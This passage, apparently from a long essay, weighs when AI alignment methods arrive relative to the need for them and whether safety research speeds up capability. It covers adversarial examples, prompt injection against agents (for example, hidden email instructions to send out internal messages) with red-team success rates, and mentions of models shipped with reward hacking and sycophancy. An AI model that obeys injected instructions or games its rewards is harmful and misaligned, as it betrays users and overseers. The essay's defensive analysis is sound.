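| Deliberative alignment, in which a model recalls rules as it reasons | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 | 2024: reasoning models | 0, 0, 0 |
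| Monitoring of written reasoning, in which a second model reads it for bad plans | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 | 2024: reasoning models | −2, +1, +2 |
| Interpretability-based monitors, which read a model's internal activity | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026: models with more control over their written reasoning | −5, −1, 0 |
| Defences against adversarial examples | 2014 | 2017 | None satisfactory | 2013: accurate image classifiers | +1, +4, not yet |
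| Defences against prompt injection | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2023: chatbots that read web pages | 0, +1, +2 |

Many of these dates are judgement calls, so a difference of one year in the table means little. Preference learning has roots older than 2011, when Akrour's group began publishing. The idea of monitoring written reasoning goes back at least to a forum post by Tamera Lanham in August 2022.

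Alignment research looks early if we judge it by when people had the ideas. Five of the nine ideas came before the need and only one came after it. The first demonstrations are more mixed, with four before the need, two in the same year and three after. No method was in routine use before it was needed. Two came into routine use in the same year as the need, four did so one or two years later, and three still haven't.

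Changing the date of need changes the verdict just as much. Deliberative alignment was two years late for resisting jailbreaks, one of its main benefits, because ChatGPT's users were already finding them in late 2022, though it looks perfectly timed for reasoning models. If the need begins with systems far beyond human ability, nothing in the table is late yet. The verdict also depends on what counts as a demonstration. Debate was seven years early if we count its first demonstration, which used pictures of digits. If only training a language model counts, the date is 2026 and debate was one year late.

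Working alignment methods seldom come far ahead of the need for them, because a new capability often creates the need and also makes the method possible. Nobody could monitor a model's written reasoning, or train a model to apply rules in it, before models wrote useful reasoning. Christiano and Radford dropped their 2017 attempt to use human feedback on a language model, most likely because the model was too weak. Researchers can show that an idea works in a toy setting years early, but a version that developers can use tends to arrive with the capability or after it. Developers then use it routinely only once they have a product that needs it. OpenAI adopted preference learning once it had paying customers who struggled to get what they wanted from GPT-3.

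For the last two methods in the table, the problem came first and researchers then looked for a defence, so neither fits the pattern of an early idea.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture, for example by calling a dog a cat. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

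Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe the usual test. If x is the picture and δ is the change, the attack succeeds when the network mislabels x + δ and

|δ_i| ≤ ε for every colour value i

For a standard set of small pictures, ε is 8/255, so each colour value can move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly under every permitted change. Researchers cannot try every change, so they run a set of strong attacks, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. One ordinary network labelled 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and had a robust accuracy of 0%.

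Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Each of these small pictures consists of 3,072 numbers. By one measure, real photos of a given kind of object vary along only about 10 independent directions, while the pictures that the ordinary network confidently assigns to that kind vary along about 3,060. The pictures it labels "cat" therefore fill almost the whole space of possible pictures and include meaningless noise, and any photo of a dog is very close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust, as the explanation predicts. This is a correlation, however, and training for robustness might both reduce the number of directions and make the networks more robust. Even the most robust networks were far from human perception.

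Adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data, has held up best as a defence. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a version that needed little computation in 2014, and Aleksander Madry and colleagues published a stronger one in 2017. Most other defences failed soon after publication. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and evaded ten methods of detecting attacks, then seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, then thirteen more published between 2018 and 2020.

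Adversarial training has a clear alignment tax, since it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. It also scales poorly to large models and protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Some newer defences are mathematically guaranteed to work, but usually only against changes to a picture even smaller than those people can't see, and they take a lot of computing. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), about 9,000 papers on the subject have produced no satisfactory long-term defence.

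One reason may be that few companies needed a defense. An image classifier can be a good product even if an expert with enough time can fool it, so the research stayed mostly academic.

### Prompt injection

Companies can't ignore prompt injection so easily. An AI agent that reads email, web pages and files will come across text by people other than its user, some of whom may hide instructions in it for the agent to follow. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions to send out the company's recent internal messages. One planted web page can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

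The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. The problem became more pressing in 2023, when chatbots such as Bing Chat began reading web pages, and again when agents could click and type. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) points out that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more for its user.

The problem is hard because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as a single stream of tokens. In 2023 Willison proposed using two models, one that reads untrusted text and another that can act. Most later defences also try to separate instructions from data, according to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026). Developers can mark where outside text begins and ends, train a model to obey only one channel, or rank instructions by their source. These methods do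 nothing against text that contains no instructions, such as a persuasive page that leads a research agent to the wrong conclusion.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separation can also make agents worse at their jobs. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to deal with a letter from her landlord, and the letter says to return a form by Friday. The agent should act on that instruction even though it came from outside. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on the situation, which an attacker can misrepresent.

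Defences against prompt injection have still improved quickly. In August 2025, Simon Willison's Weblog quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." That December, OpenAI conceded that the problem might never be fully solved, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. In July 2026, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier still considered prevention impossible in general but thought developers were getting much better at blocking specific cases. A commenter doubted that prevention was impossible, since a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

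The improvement at OpenAI came partly from a new form of adversarial training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that learns to attack other models while they learn to resist it and still finish their original tasks. OpenAI used as much computing power on it as on some of its largest post-training runs. In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier, and its normal capabilities were unaffected. The basic idea dates from 2014, but it needed a language model capable enough to be a good attacker.

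Anthropic's results for two successive models come from two tests. The first used a fixed set of attacks. The second used an attacker that had improved its methods against earlier models, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks: success on one attempt | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
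| Coding: attempts that succeeded | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Coding: scenarios with at least one success | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Coding: the same, with extra checks on incoming text | 15 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Only about one attempt in 180 succeeded against Opus 5 without the extra checks, but at least one succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios. Image researchers use the stricter measure, counting a picture as a failure if any permitted change fools the network. Although this is harsher than real life, where repeated attempts risk detection, a patient attacker needs only one success.

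Success against one attacker may not carry over to others either. In Anthropic's test, fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, barely less than the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's sixfold improvement, which was on a different kind of test, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 against earlier versions of GPT-Red. But the results are a reason not to rely on a developer's own attacker. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

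### When a defence is good enough

For prompt injection, the date when a defence "arrives" depends on how reliable it has to be. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in nines:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Here p is the chance of success, so 90% is one nine and 99.9% is three nines. Against 15 attempts, Opus 4.8 had about 1.3 nines and Opus 5 had about 1.7. That may be enough for an agent that summarises recipes but far too little for one that can move money.

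The required number of nines also rises as developers trust agents with more. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models are better aligned on many measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. At a July workshop described in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Stephan Rabanser of Princeton reported that the accuracy of AI agents had climbed steadily over recent generations while their reliability had stayed almost flat. A method that was ready in time for one generation of agents can therefore be too unreliable when the next arrives, even if it works as well as before.

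### The methods people remember

People still discuss most of the methods in the table, and they are more likely to remember a method that ended up in a product. To correct for this, we can start from the ideas of a particular year and see what became of them.

Of the approaches that alignment researchers were pursuing in 2015, only learning from human evaluations became a standard part of making chatbots. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all date from around 2018. No company is known to routinely use the full versions of these methods, although developers do use critics that resemble parts of them. Most early ideas therefore probably don't become products, and a table of famous methods makes alignment research look more successful than it has been.

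The same selection affects the apparent link between alignment and capability. Preference learning, Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment all made assistants more useful or cheaper to train. Debate is slower than ordinary training, process supervision needs expensive labels, and adversarial training on images lowers accuracy. If companies adopt the methods that help their products, the best-known alignment methods will be unusually good for capability, even if most alignment research isn't. The two kinds of monitoring are partial exceptions because they don't improve a model's answers, though companies that let agents work unattended have their own reasons to catch misbehaviour.

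Recent methods also seem to reach products faster. Preference learning took five years to go from its first demonstration to routine use, while every later method that reached routine use did so within a year. Some of this speedup is probably real, because companies now have alignment teams and products to put the methods in. But a method first shown working in 2025 appears in the table as a success only if developers adopted it almost at once, and methods that take longer to be adopted still look like failures.

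### Must safety research wait for capable models?

Christiano expects safety work to be most useful on systems that are nearly dangerous, because only they will show realistic forms of reward hacking and deception. He also thinks a field should solve its problems one at a time. Before anyone had built RLHF, people could only guess how it would fail. He says much early alignment work addressed problems that matter only if human feedback is too expensive to use. Bai and colleagues found that alignment training harmed small models but helped large ones, which also supports working with capable models.

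Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important problems are neglected and can be worked on now. They see no need for safety researchers to advance capabilities themselves, since everyone else is already doing so and safety researchers can use the results. They also see harm in waiting. The designers of early Internet protocols did not build in security, and this still causes problems today. A report for the US Department of Defense estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. And in a crisis, decision-makers use whatever ideas are already available.

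The record supports parts of both arguments. Debate went years without a real test because language models couldn't argue well enough, which supports Christiano's argument. Prompt injection seems to resemble the Internet case, since developers are now trying to add a separation that the basic design lacks. But the researchers who designed the transformer in 2017 were working on translation and would have struggled to foresee agents that read emails from strangers.

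Adversarial examples are the best test of early work, because thousands of researchers studied them on small networks long before chatbots. They found no lasting defence, but they learned that there is little reason to trust a defence until someone who fully understands how it works has tried to break it. Anthropic now gives the same reason for testing its models against attackers that adapt. Adversarial training also turned out to be useful for language models. These are modest results for 9,000 papers, but they suggest that testing methods may carry over to new technology better than particular fixes do.

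The two positions are also closer than they sound, because someone can agree that the best experiments need strong models without helping to build them. The positions differ mainly on how much of the important work can be done before those models exist.

### Who is working on superhuman systems?

The same disagreement came up in June 2026, when Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), in *PSA*, complained that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They listed as exceptions the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, probably a new organisation called Sequent, and some scattered individuals. Most other people in AI safety, they wrote, work on evaluations, control, policy or the behaviour of current models. They didn't call this a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment, but they thought many people assumed that more researchers did.

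One commenter replying to *PSA* estimated that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work, counting research on current models whose lessons are likely to carry over. Others doubted that the lessons would carry over. One suggested that someone who wants to align today's systems will be drawn to methods that work because the models are still weak. Another commenter said that theory without experiments has a poor record, but that an experiment on aligning a superintelligence requires building one, which might be fatal.

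Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more comfortable with learning from each generation of models. But early in 2026 he told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that simple scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but he still thought a lot would stop working once models were far more capable than people.

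Irving, who first proposed the debate method with Christiano and Amodei, has founded a nonprofit called Resolution to pursue neglected approaches. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he said the leading companies had broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence, and that nobody had a strong argument that the plans would work. He expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, so alignment methods would be needed by around 2028 or 2029. A method first shown to work at the end of 2026 would be in routine use by then if companies adopted it as quickly as Constitutional AI, but not until 2031 if they adopted it at the pace of preference learning.

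## What the coupling means for putting safety ahead of capability

If alignment methods usually become usable only around the time people need them, alignment research that also advances capability may do more harm than good, because people will need those methods sooner. That depends on how much the research adds to safety and to capability, and on how much extra safety a more capable system requires.

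Suppose researchers could measure safety and capability in units, and every extra unit of capability required r extra units of safety. A project that adds a units of safety and b units of capability then helps on balance only if

a > r × b

The balance depends heavily on b, as two examples with invented numbers and r set to 2 show. A monitor that catches misbehaving agents adds 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capability, because engineers also use it to find bugs, so the balance is 10 − 2, or +8. A reward model that makes chatbots both more honest and better at their jobs adds the same 10 units of safety but 6 of capability, so the balance is 10 − 12, or −2.

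Christiano defends RLHF by arguing that others would soon have developed it anyway, which implies that b was smaller than it looked. If rivals would have produced five of the reward model's six units of capability without the project, it is responsible for only one unit, and the balance becomes +8. But rivals who built the same reward model would get the honesty gain as well. If five-sixths of both gains were coming anyway, the project is responsible for about 1.7 units of safety and 1 of capability, and the balance is still slightly negative, at −0.3. So when one method produces both gains, Christiano's argument reduces the harm but doesn't turn it into a benefit. The project is a net benefit only if starting early also helped safety in some other way, as Christiano says it did.

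Nobody knows r, the number of units of safety needed to offset one unit of capability, and it probably rises as developers trust agents with more. A project that adds 10 units of safety and 4 of capability helps if r is 2 but does harm if r is 3.

### How much spillover is too much

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) uses a model of competing AI companies to derive a threshold for spillovers. In the underlying model, which Tan published in 2025, each company fears that a rival will release powerful AI first. Companies may therefore release a system even when the expected damage outweighs the expected gain. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the Suicide Region. Enough alignment research eliminates this region by making the system safe to release.

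Kapelko imagines an intermediary that helps companies share data, computing power and research. It charges a fee to cover the extra danger each deal creates, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, and spends the money on alignment research. A fraction ρ of that spending advances capability instead. The alignment research has to close the Suicide Region before the leading company's AI becomes valuable enough to trigger a release. More funding can achieve this only if

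ρ < τΓα / (τΓα + L\*κ)

Here τ is the time companies spend on safety research before a release, Γ measures how far the leading company is from the trigger, and α is how much safety the money buys. L\* is the amount of safety still missing, and κ is how much the leaked money speeds up capability. If τΓα were 3 and L\*κ were 1, the highest tolerable leak would be 75% of alignment funding. If L\* were three times as large, the limit would be 50%.

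This is the same test as a > r × b. The money buys α(1 − ρ) of safety and κρ of capability, and L\*/(τΓ) takes the place of r. In Kapelko's model, r is therefore higher when more safety is missing and lower when powerful AI is further away.

Enough funding always succeeds below the threshold, but no amount is enough above it. Kapelko points out that this result depends on a simplification, which is that safety research moves at its current pace for the whole period, even though it was slower in earlier years. If safety instead builds up year by year, the time it takes falls only with the square root of funding, while the time until the dangerous release can fall almost in proportion to funding, because the leak grows with the budget.

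Suppose safety research needs 12 years on the present budget, and the leak brings the release forward from 10 years away to 9.1. With four times the budget, the research takes 6 years and the release comes after 7.1, so the research finishes first. With a hundred times the budget, the research takes 1.2 years, but the release comes after 0.9. In this stricter version, if there is any leak at all, a large enough budget will bring the release before the research is finished.

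Several of the assumptions are doubtful. Kapelko assumes that every extra dollar buys as much safety as the one before, though good researchers are scarce. He also assumes that safety research proceeds at the same pace however weak the available AI is, but debate and RLHF for language models both became feasible only once models improved. Finally, the intermediary's deals speed up the companies, but the calculation of the release date includes only the leaked research money.

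Measuring ρ would be harder still. Kapelko proposes using the correlations from Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* study and refusing grants above a limit. But a correlation between benchmark scores isn't a share of money. The 88.8% correlation between capability and QuALITY, the test on long texts, doesn't mean 89% of a grant for scalable oversight would speed up capability. Some of the correlations are also negative, which ρ can't be. The threshold is useful mainly for showing what funders would need to know, none of which they now know very precisely.

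### When safer technology invites more risk

Companies may also respond to a safer technology by taking risks they previously avoided, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. The political scientist Robert Trager and co-authors have shown with game theory that competitors may respond to a safety advance in this way, and that the total danger can then rise.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two companies race to build the same AI. The winner gains 100 points if no disaster follows, and both companies lose 100 points if one does. Companies that work at the same speed are equally likely to win, and a company that rushes beats a careful one 80% of the time. The chance of disaster depends on whether the winner was careful or rushed. A new safety method makes both careful and rushed work safer.

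| | Before the new method | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if the winner was careful | 4% | 2% |
| Chance of disaster if the winner rushed | 30% | 10% |
| A company's expected points if both are careful | 44 | 47 |
| If it rushes and its rival is careful | 31 | 64 |
| If it is careful and its rival rushes | −6 | 11 |
| If both rush | 5 | 35 |

Before the method arrives, a company with a careful rival does best by being careful too. Afterwards, a company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush, and the chance of disaster rises from 4% to 10%.

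The outcome depends on whether the companies were already rushing. If both were, neither had a reason to stop on its own, and the new method cuts the danger from 30% to 10%. AI companies are already in a hurry, so this kind of backfire may be less likely for them than for a cautious industry. They can still take more risk in other ways, such as giving better-defended agents access to email and bank accounts.

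### Choosing work without side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika would keep b as close to zero as possible. A big advantage of this is that a project with no effect on capability passes the test whatever the value of r.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection to show how a researcher could check whether a method improves safety by more than its effect on capability would predict. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones also tend to be better at noticing images unlike their training data, so someone who trains a more accurate classifier will usually get a better anomaly detector without doing any safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot accuracy against anomaly detection for many classifiers. One method that raised accuracy improved anomaly detection only as much as the higher accuracy would predict. Other methods improved it by more than that, and Hendrycks and Mazeika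 count only this kind of improvement as differential progress.

They suggest a similar choice for work on human values. Training a model on lasting values, such as friendship and knowledge, should add less to its capability than training it on what users like in a summary or a piece of code.

They also offer the looser standard of improving the ratio of safety to capability. When safety is already in short supply, a project can meet this standard and still make the shortage worse. Suppose there are 50 units of safety and 100 of capability, and each unit of capability needs one of safety, so 50 units of safety are missing. A project that adds 6 units of safety and 8 of capability raises the ratio from 0.50 to 0.52, but it also raises the shortage from 50 units to 52. The stricter standard of avoiding capability side effects altogether doesn't have this problem.

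However, such a test detects only how a method affects the model being studied. Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads would have passed easily, because it contributed to capability only later, when other people designed H3. Kapelko concedes that there is still no accepted way to tell which interpretability research helps safety more than capability, so some leakage will remain whatever funders do.

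Christiano thinks safety researchers are too few to speed AI up much, so they should accept a modest speedup in exchange for a large gain in alignment. A strict rule against such side effects would have avoided some arguments in the field, but it would also have excluded several alignment methods that companies adopted, including RLHF and probably Constitutional AI.

### Letting competition spread the method

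*The case for a negative alignment tax* draws the opposite lesson from that record, arguing that researchers should look for methods that improve both alignment and capability, then let competition spread them.

The argument is strongest when adoption is the main obstacle. Suppose a method with no side effects adds 10 units of safety wherever developers use it, but only 10% of them do. Another method adds 6 units of safety and 3 of capability, and 90% of developers use it. With r at 1, the first method contributes a net 1 unit and the second contributes 2.7. With r at 2, the second method's net contribution falls to zero. Wider adoption multiplies the harm as well as the benefit, so it can't justify a method that fails the basic test.

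The post's preferred candidates are "prosocial" systems, which would take others' interests into account when they plan. An assistant that predicts how its actions will affect others might be safer and more pleasant to work with. This is plausible for assistants, but there is less evidence for it than for RLHF. A better understanding of people could also help a system manipulate them.

A commenter on the post objected that a company compares an alignment method with other ways of spending the same money. If an alignment project raises capability by 2 points and the company could have bought 5 points for the same price, it ends up 3 points lower than it could have been. The post's defenders replied that some alignment methods might be the cheapest way to improve certain abilities. InstructGPT was one such case. But once every company has made the cheap improvements, the next alignment method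 has to compete with whatever else the company could do.

Many alignment researchers seem comfortable with this approach. The post reports a survey by AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, in which about 70% of respondents disagreed that alignment research which "has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done".

The 70% who disagreed with the statement may still oppose work with large side effects, because almost any research has some probability of advancing capabilities. The figure also combines people who disagreed strongly with people who disagreed somewhat. A random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but nothing suggests the respondents were a random sample. The survey covered grant-funded researchers, who may think differently from staff at AI companies, and people who believe alignment research does harm have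 probably left the field. AE Studio also works on the kind of methods the post recommends. The survey is decent evidence that a complete ban would be unpopular among independent alignment researchers in 2024, but it didn't measure how much spillover they would accept, and it doesn't show whether they are right.

### Work that can't be hurried

In the simple model, all units of safety are interchangeable. In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that they aren't, because some research can be split among many people and some has to happen in sequence. A hundred people can run a hundred experiments at once, but they can't finish a theory a hundred times as fast if each idea depends on the one before it. Soares thought alignment relied more on sequential work than capabilities research did.

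If he is right, a project can have an excellent balance of safety to capability and still be a mistake. Suppose that an essential theory needs ten years of sequential work and powerful AI is 12 years away. A project then produces many useful safety results but also brings powerful AI three years closer. The theorists now have only nine years, and hiring more of them won't make up for the lost year. On this view, people should be very reluctant to trade the calendar time that theory needs for other kinds of safety.

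In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) doubts that theorists would solve alignment even with more time. Prosaic alignment means working with the kinds of AI that already exist, and Halberstadt doesn't expect its methods to carry over to superintelligence. But theorists have worked on alignment for years without coming close to a solution, while AI aligned only with prosaic methods has proved the Riemann hypothesis. A later model might therefore solve alignment theory too, if prosaic methods keep it trustworthy enough to ask. Today's theorists could prepare by dividing alignment into well-defined mathematical problems.

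An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could also do ten years of sequential thinking in about ten weeks. But the Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement, and a proof of it can be checked. Much of alignment theory is working out what the precise statement should be, which is the kind of AI work people find hardest to judge. Halberstadt's hope therefore depends on how much of the theory can be turned into mathematics.

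### Keeping results private

Researchers who want to do work with a high b can also try to keep other people from using it. In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping its new research private by default. In 2022 Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London, began sorting its projects into public, private and secret, with only named people allowed to know about the secret ones.

Secrecy works best when a result's effect on capability depends on outsiders learning about it, but its effect on safety doesn't. The reward model in the opening illustration had 10 units of safety, 6 of capability and a balance of 10 − (2 × 6), or −2. If secrecy removed 90% of the capability gain and only 60% of the safety gain, the balance would be 4 − 1.2, or +2.8. If it removed 90% of both, the balance would be 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, and little of either gain would remain.

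To improve safety, alignment research usually has to reach the companies that build the most powerful models, and those companies are also best placed to use it for capability. Keeping results secret also limits outside criticism. MIRI announced in 2020 that the line of research it had been keeping private had largely failed, and outsiders had little chance to help it find that out sooner or to learn from the attempt.

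The dispute over interpretability showed how hard it is to judge in advance which findings are dangerous. A sensible compromise may be to withhold a few results that would obviously speed up training and publish the rest. This works only if researchers can recognise those results and no one else is about to find them.

### Slowing capability directly

All these strategies leave the pace of capability research to other people. Carlsmith (March 2026) argues for changing that pace in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He works at Anthropic but wrote it in a personal capacity. Safety research takes time even when AI does most of it. If each new generation of models arrives before anyone has learned to make it safe, better safety research may not be enough.

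A rough calculation shows why delay appeals to people who worry about spillovers. Someone with five years left before powerful AI can do five years of alignment research. If that person instead delays powerful AI by six days, 300 alignment researchers gain a total of about five years. By the same arithmetic, work that speeds AI up takes time away from all of them. Christiano estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI a few days closer, and that loss has to be multiplied by the number of people who could have used those days. The calculation treats all research time as equally valuable, though, and few individuals can be confident of causing even six days of delay.

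Carlsmith thinks AI companies and countries may be in a stag hunt, in which each side wants to do what the other does. People often assume they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you have a reason to race too. But if the rival is going slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning may not be worth that. The two companies in the earlier table were in a stag hunt until the new safety method put them in a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith adds that some competitors may not believe in the danger at all, in which case they will race regardless.

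#### What a pause costs

If safe superintelligence would save lives, delaying it would let more people die. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy to achieve each year for a few years, but harder to keep up for decades. So the case for a pause depends on how quickly safety improves during it, not just on how high the risk is.

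In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks people worry too much about stopping for too long. She thinks the stakes of too much regulation are tiny compared with those of too little, and that a society that had paused something so valuable would be unlikely to forget about it. Carlsmith gives more weight to other dangers, such as that an international body strong enough to enforce a pause might concentrate power, or that democracies that slow down could lose their lead to authoritarian states.

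#### Where coupling makes a pause harder

Governments can watch chip factories and large data centres fairly easily, but they can't watch ideas. Carlsmith cites an estimate from 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading company pauses and the research continues elsewhere, a secret project with a fraction f of its computing power catches up after

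8 × log₂(1/f) months

This gives a little over two years for a project with 10% of the leader's computing power and about four and a half years for one with 1%. A pause would probably slow the research down and lengthen these times, but AI that does research could shorten them. If the halving time fell to four months, the times would be half as long. Carlsmith concludes that a pause of a few years is realistic with enough political will, but that a pause of decades would be very hard to maintain.

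Spillovers make this worse. Carlsmith wants alignment research, including research by AI systems, to continue during a pause because that is the pause's main purpose. But if the research also produces better training methods, secret projects can use them, and the pause gets shorter. Approving new models raises a similar problem, because international inspectors would need to see how a model works to judge whether it is safe, and its makers would expect the details to reach their rivals. A policy of secrecy makes inspection even harder.

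Someone who thinks coupling is very tight could argue for stopping alignment research too. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this, arguing that people can't currently solve alignment and should first find ways to make human researchers more intelligent. Carlsmith disagrees, partly because he expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade.

#### Who slows down first

A single company can slow down without any agreement. Carlsmith calls one version of this "burning a lead", in which a company gets ahead of its rivals and then spends the extra time on safety. It has only as much time as its lead allows, and it has to race to get that lead.

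Writers debated this plan publicly in November 2026. The essayist Scott Alexander had criticised campaigners who want worried staff at AI companies to stop work and warn the public. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) says Alexander wants to keep open the option of safety-minded companies building very powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, then working on its safety and releasing it at the last possible moment. The post objects that in practice this is the same as an openly domineering plan to win the race. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander still supports a global pause, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it may appear.

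Hendrycks and Mazeika had already rejected the plan in 2022. They doubted that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and thought that a team able to do so might still reduce risk more by putting the resources into safety research. Tight coupling adds another difficulty, because safety research the leading company publishes may help its rivals catch up.

A coordinated slowdown would avoid the need for a lead, and it now has some support inside the industry. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that AI companies' warnings now include calls to "pace the frontier" by coordinating on slower progress. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* complains that people who take on enormous difficulties in technical alignment often dismiss slowing AI down because it would be difficult. The complaint is fair, although technical researchers can at least start without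 anyone else's agreement. Putting off a slowdown is also risky, because governments may lose the ability to restrain AI as it develops, a danger that MIRI examines in *The Closing Window* (2026).

#### Does alignment work get in the way?

Some advocates of a slowdown worry that alignment research reduces the pressure on companies to stop. They argue that companies would have to stop if they couldn't make their models behave. Halberstadt calls this naive because, in Halberstadt's view, companies have too much money at stake and without regulation would find superficial fixes that seem to work and then fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations.

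Companies have kept releasing models with known reward hacking and sycophancy, which gives Halberstadt's view some support. But the worry may apply better to governments than to companies. A politician who sees chatbots behaving well has less reason to vote for a costly pause.

Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated how to divide money and effort between aligning AI and slowing it down in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They exchanged private statements and revised them until both were satisfied, and their positions moved much closer together. In a comment on Halberstadt's post, Herd concluded that people should work on both. He thinks alignment research interferes only slightly with efforts to slow AI down, and that each could save us in situations where the other wouldn't.

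### Which strategy fits which belief

Most of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about how closely the two kinds of progress are linked and how much time alignment needs.

| Belief about coupling and timing | Strategy it supports | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects vary a lot between projects, and researchers can measure them early | Choose work with no capability side effects | Most capability gains come later, from other people's uses |
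| The best methods improve both, and companies will race whatever anyone does | Seek methods that improve both | Each gain in capability needs a lot of extra safety, or companies respond by taking more risk |
| Essential theory takes many years in sequence | Protect theoretical work and avoid anything that brings powerful AI closer | The theory needs capable models, or AI can do it quickly |
| A few results would speed up capability, and others won't find them soon | Withhold those results | Rivals find them anyway, or alignment researchers elsewhere need them |
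| Coupling is tight, and alignment needs more time than the race allows | Restrain capability directly | Secret projects catch up, or safety barely improves during the pause |

Beliefs about timing also affect when to slow down. If most alignment methods have to wait for capable models, as debate did, a month's pause is more useful once there are strong models to study, and part of a pause that comes too early is wasted. If theory is the bottleneck, a month's pause is about equally useful whenever it comes, so starting early is safer because slowing down may be impossible later.

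The hardest case is tight coupling with a high r and little hope of an agreement. Methods that improve both alignment and capability would do harm, alignment work that doesn't advance capability would be scarce, and theory would be too slow. But the chance of an agreement depends partly on technology. Carlsmith mentions chips that reveal their location and ways of proving how much computing power a training run used. Work on such tools adds little to what AI can do and could make it easier for rivals to trust each other to stop.
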